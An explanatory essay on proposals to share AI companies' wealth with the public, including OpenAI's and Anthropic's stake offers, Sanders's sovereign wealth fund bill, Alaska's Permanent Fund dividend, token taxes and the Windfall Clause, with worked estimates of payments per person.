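OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give its returns to citizens in a paper published on 6 April, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's own summary, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By July the Financial Times was reporting a more specific offer. As Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes it, OpenAI would donate between 1% and 5% of its shares to the federal government, at no cost to taxpayers. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants other AI companies to give similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Nobody had agreed final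 terms.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that would take ten times as much. According to its official summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax of half its shares on any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from the AI business within 90 days, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party.

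The threshold would give a growing company good reason to keep its AI sales just below it, because a company with $199 million in AI sales keeps all its shares while one with $201 million loses half.

President Trump has been vaguer, speaking in June of "a partnership with the American public" and saying his team would look into it, according to NDTV's *Trump Says His Team Will 'Look Into' US Taking Stake*. His administration has taken stakes in 41 companies in other deals, without approval from Congress, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In November he said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) reports.

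These deals give the Treasury assets but citizens no legal claim on them. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel in August 2025. The stake's value rose to $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The remaining gain would come to nearly $100 per US resident if divided equally.

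Under a private plan announced on 18 October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which Anthropic hadn't disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, Anthropic would pass five of these steps by growing to ten times the baseline, and the fund could reach 15%. The fund might give money to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations", according to the company, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. But Anthropic would wholly own the fund, and nobody outside the company would have a right to a payment.

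| Plan | Size | Who would hold the shares | Who would vote them | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's donation | 1–5% of OpenAI, perhaps of other companies too | A federal fund or citizens' accounts | Not settled | Congress, if a law sets up the fund; otherwise not settled |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of large AI companies | A federal fund | Seven commissioners | Congress, by an ordinary law |
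| Trump's "partnership" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's fund | 5%, with possible additions | A company that Anthropic owns | Not disclosed | Anthropic, within whatever rules it adopts |

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said the senator's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but Trump could still veto it.

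### What people would receive

Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion. That is about $2,350 for each of the 340 million US residents. A fund meant to last can't pay that out all at once, so the table illustrates a yearly payout of 4% of the fund's value. Its first row uses OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

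| Stake | Value per resident | Yearly payment | Yearly payment if the companies grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $184 | $7 | $74 |
| 5% of the six companies | $2,350 | $94 | $940 |
| 50% of the six companies | $23,500 | $940 | $9,400 |

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, gives a similar figure for his plan. A $7 trillion fund that paid out 5% a year would provide just over $1,000 per person annually. The bill would also let the Treasury spend that money on health care, education and housing, so people might receive much less in cash.

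At $940 per person, a family of four would receive $3,760 a year, which would matter a good deal to a poor household. None of these payments could replace wages. The US economy produces roughly $90,000 per resident a year, and if workers get about 60% of that, their pay is $54,000 per resident. The six companies would have to become about 57 times as valuable for a 50% stake to pay that much, and about 570 times as valuable for a 5% stake to do so.

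The tenfold column also depends on the fund keeping all its AI shares. OpenAI's paper suggested a more diversified fund, which is safer but gains less from a boom. If half the money were in other assets whose value didn't change, the 5% stake would pay about $520 instead of $940 after tenfold growth, and $52 instead of $9 if AI companies lost nine-tenths of their value. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any such losses. Taxpayers wouldn't lose money, since the government wouldn't have paid for the shares, but the dividend would shrink with the share price.

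Hill and Menke think OpenAI's plan would eventually use up the fund. They calculate that selling a tenth of the shares each year, while the rest grew by 10% a year, would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years. That would pay each resident an average of about $410 a year, after which payments would stop. A permanent fund with the same growth would pay $94 in the first year and take about 27 years to reach $410. The permanent fund would therefore favor later generations over people who lose their jobs soon.

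Under their own, much larger plan, the government would sell an extra $200 billion of bonds every month for ten years and buy funds that hold shares in every large company. They expect $21 trillion to remain after the government repays the $24 trillion it borrowed, but that figure leaves out interest. At the returns they assume, 10% on shares and 4.5% on bonds, the shares would be worth about $40 trillion after ten years and the government would owe about $30 trillion, including interest, leaving about $10 trillion. If shares did worse than bonds over the decade, taxpayers would owe the difference.

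### A regulator with shares

In June the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios points out that the government would have had a financial interest in that decision if it had owned part of the company. Suppose a delay cuts OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $125 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose about $6 billion, or $18 per resident, while one with a 50% stake would lose $62.5 billion, or $184 per resident. The smaller loss is unlikely to sway an official who thinks a model could shut down hospitals, but the larger one might.

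Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Such a government might favour its own companies over their competitors. Officials can also have private interests. CBS News reports that the White House helped reinstate Nvidia's chief executive in November and that Trump holds tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. A White House spokesman said outside institutions manage Trump's investments and denied any conflict of interest.

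Kalash proposes keeping the shares in a fund separate from any ministry that regulates AI companies or buys from them. The fund would have few or no votes, and any board members it appointed would handle only financial matters. The law would also rule out bailouts and any exemption from liability or competition rules. These precautions are sensible, but a president could still pressure the regulator directly. Sanders's commissioners, by contrast, would vote the public's shares, but the bill requires them to promote both public safety and "financial solvency", so they would face the conflict themselves.

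Voters would still face a conflict of interest even if the fund were separate from the regulator. Monitor.hr's *Filantropi s agendom* relays a warning that people with small stakes may have to choose between protecting their jobs and protecting the value of their shares. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by a fifth would cost each resident $19 a year with a 5% public stake and $188 with a 50% stake. Companies may see this conflict as an advantage, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things.

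### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982, which makes it the best available test of how long such a payment lasts. In 1976, during the state's oil boom, voters amended its constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state must keep this money invested but may spend the earnings. A separate law contains a formula for the dividend. The formula takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, slightly more than one average year's income, and divides half of that among eligible residents, including children.

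In 2016 low oil prices had left Alaska with a deficit of more than $3 billion, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each resident got $1,022, about half of what the formula required. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the governor in 2017. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for one purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment had made no exception for dividends. The legislature therefore has to approve the money every year, and the governor can veto it, regardless of the formula.

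In an advisory vote in 1999, about 83% of Alaska voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2018 they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay the full dividend set by the formula, but the legislature refused.

Alaska's dividend was $1,000 in 2025. The state's fund holds over $89 billion, according to Sanders's bill summary, or about $120,000 for each of its roughly 740,000 residents. State law now allows an annual withdrawal of about 5%, or about $6,000 per resident, so residents got about a sixth of the available money in cash. If Congress treated an AI fund the same way, about $16 of the $94 from a 5% stake would be paid in cash.

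The money Alaska doesn't pay out as dividends funds schools, roads and other services, and Alaskans pay no state income tax. But the dividend cut took as much from a poor family's child as from an oil executive, whereas an income tax would have taken more from the executive.

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect of the dividend on the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason employment didn't fall is that people spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs and offsets any choice to work less. Because the dividend is only one or two thousand dollars, these results can't show what people would do with enough to live on.

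The evidence on income is mixed. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016) that the dividend kept roughly 15,000 to 25,000 people a year out of poverty. But a 2017 study by Kyle Kozminski and Jungho Baek found that it increased inequality, perhaps because richer households can invest the money while poorer ones have to spend it.

### Making a dividend harder to take away

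Alaska's government cut a popular payment even though it still needed votes. Suppose Congress creates an AI dividend now, and thirty years later a president whose machines do most of the work and policing wants the money for a war. Citizens living on the dividend would have little leverage left to defend it.

A government can also let a dividend lose its value without abolishing it. Iran began paying nearly every resident 455,000 rials a month in December 2010, worth about $45 at the time. It left the amount unchanged for years while inflation eroded most of its value. A payment set as a percentage of a fund would be harder to erode in this way.

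Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public". He has promised one of his own SpaceX shares to every child in America in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that this would cost $11 billion for 72 million children, or about $150 each.

Individual ownership has a legal advantage in the United States. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them. But the Constitution requires the government to compensate people if it takes shares they own in their own names. Taking shares from every household is also politically harder than changing one line of a budget.

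Citizens who own their shares can sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many poor people sold theirs cheaply for cash, which helped a few buyers gather large holdings. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using the money in an emergency. Individual ownership also does not always deter a government from taking the assets. In 2010 Hungary told about three million people with private pension accounts to move their savings to the state or lose future state pension rights, and all but about 100,000 moved them.

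A constitution could protect the dividend itself, as Alaska's protects the fund. Alaska's experience is encouraging, because politicians there have cut the unprotected payment but left the protected principal alone. A federal amendment would need approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states, which makes it hard to pass but also hard to repeal. It would still protect the dividend only if courts could make officials obey it. In the same year as the pension changes, Hungary's governing party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to limit the constitutional court's power over budget and tax laws.

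Voting shares could also give citizens some leverage that doesn't depend on their work. If citizens held half the votes in every large AI company, they could elect directors who refused to build surveillance systems for a ruler. Small shareholders rarely vote, so citizens would probably need associations to vote on their behalf. Even then, a ruler with an obedient army could ignore the directors. Ownership and constitutional rules therefore protect well against a legislature short of money, but much less well against a ruler who no longer has to obey a court.

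### Taxes on AI use

A government could raise money from AI without owning any of it. *Position* proposes a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens, or pieces of text, that a model processes for its users. At a 10% rate, a company that billed a user $1 would owe the government 10 cents. If American consumers spent a hypothetical $100 billion a year on AI, the tax would raise $10 billion, or about $29 per resident.

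Companies might under-report the number of tokens, since customers see only the output, so the cloud company that runs the model would check the count. It would first test the system from outside, then fall back on an average rate for that type of model, and inspect the system itself only as a last resort. Checking would be difficult when people run a model on their own computers, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem.

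The proposal exempts AI that one business buys from another, to avoid discouraging investment. If an accounting firm replaced 50 employees with AI, it would pay no token tax, though it had paid payroll tax on their salaries. The exemption therefore leaves much of the work that AI might take from people untaxed, unless another tax applies to the firm's services.

A token tax does not make the regulator a shareholder, but a government that relied on it would still have a reason to encourage AI use. As with any tax on AI sold to households, the government would lose revenue if citizens became destitute, but it would not lose much if a few rich customers paid most of the tax.

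### Sharing with people abroad

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI's wealth must benefit humanity because AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, but his fund would pay only Americans. A 50% stake in Hill and Menke's six companies, divided among the world's population of about 8.2 billion, would pay each person about $39 a year. After tenfold growth it would pay $390, more than a third of the yearly income of someone living on $3 a day. That amount would make much less difference to most Americans.

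Other governments are looking for their own share. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim of Malaysia said in November that he agreed in principle with an AI wealth fund and had asked ministries to study Sanders's proposal, according to Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026). Malaysia already sets conditions for foreign AI investors. As a condition of what Anwar called a $15 billion investment, Google is to put about $146 million into water infrastructure and train 1,000 young people. The infrastructure money is about 1% of the investment, or about $4 per Malaysian. Many poorer countries lack even Malaysia's ability to bargain over sites for data centres.

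Such countries could raise revenue from a token tax without American permission, because each government would collect it where people use the AI. AI companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their profits to countries with low taxes, because it would depend on where their customers are. But the United States could retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

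*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes a voluntary alternative, in which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any profits that amount to a substantial share of the world economy. Suppose a company promised 20% of its annual profits above $1.2 trillion, which is about 1% of world output. If it earned $6 trillion in a year, it would owe $960 billion, or about $117 for every person on Earth. If the company saw only a 1% chance of earning that much, the promise's expected cost would be $9.6 billion, so it might agree in exchange for public goodwill.

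Such a promise could also make a race less dangerous, because a company that shares in its rival's success loses less by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that in many scenarios companies would benefit from making the promise, and that they would make it more often when the race was more dangerous.

A company may try to escape the promise once the profits arrive, and people abroad would have to rely on courts in its home country to enforce it. They would be worse off if that country's government took control of the company, because the government could forbid payments to foreigners, much as a US directive cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.
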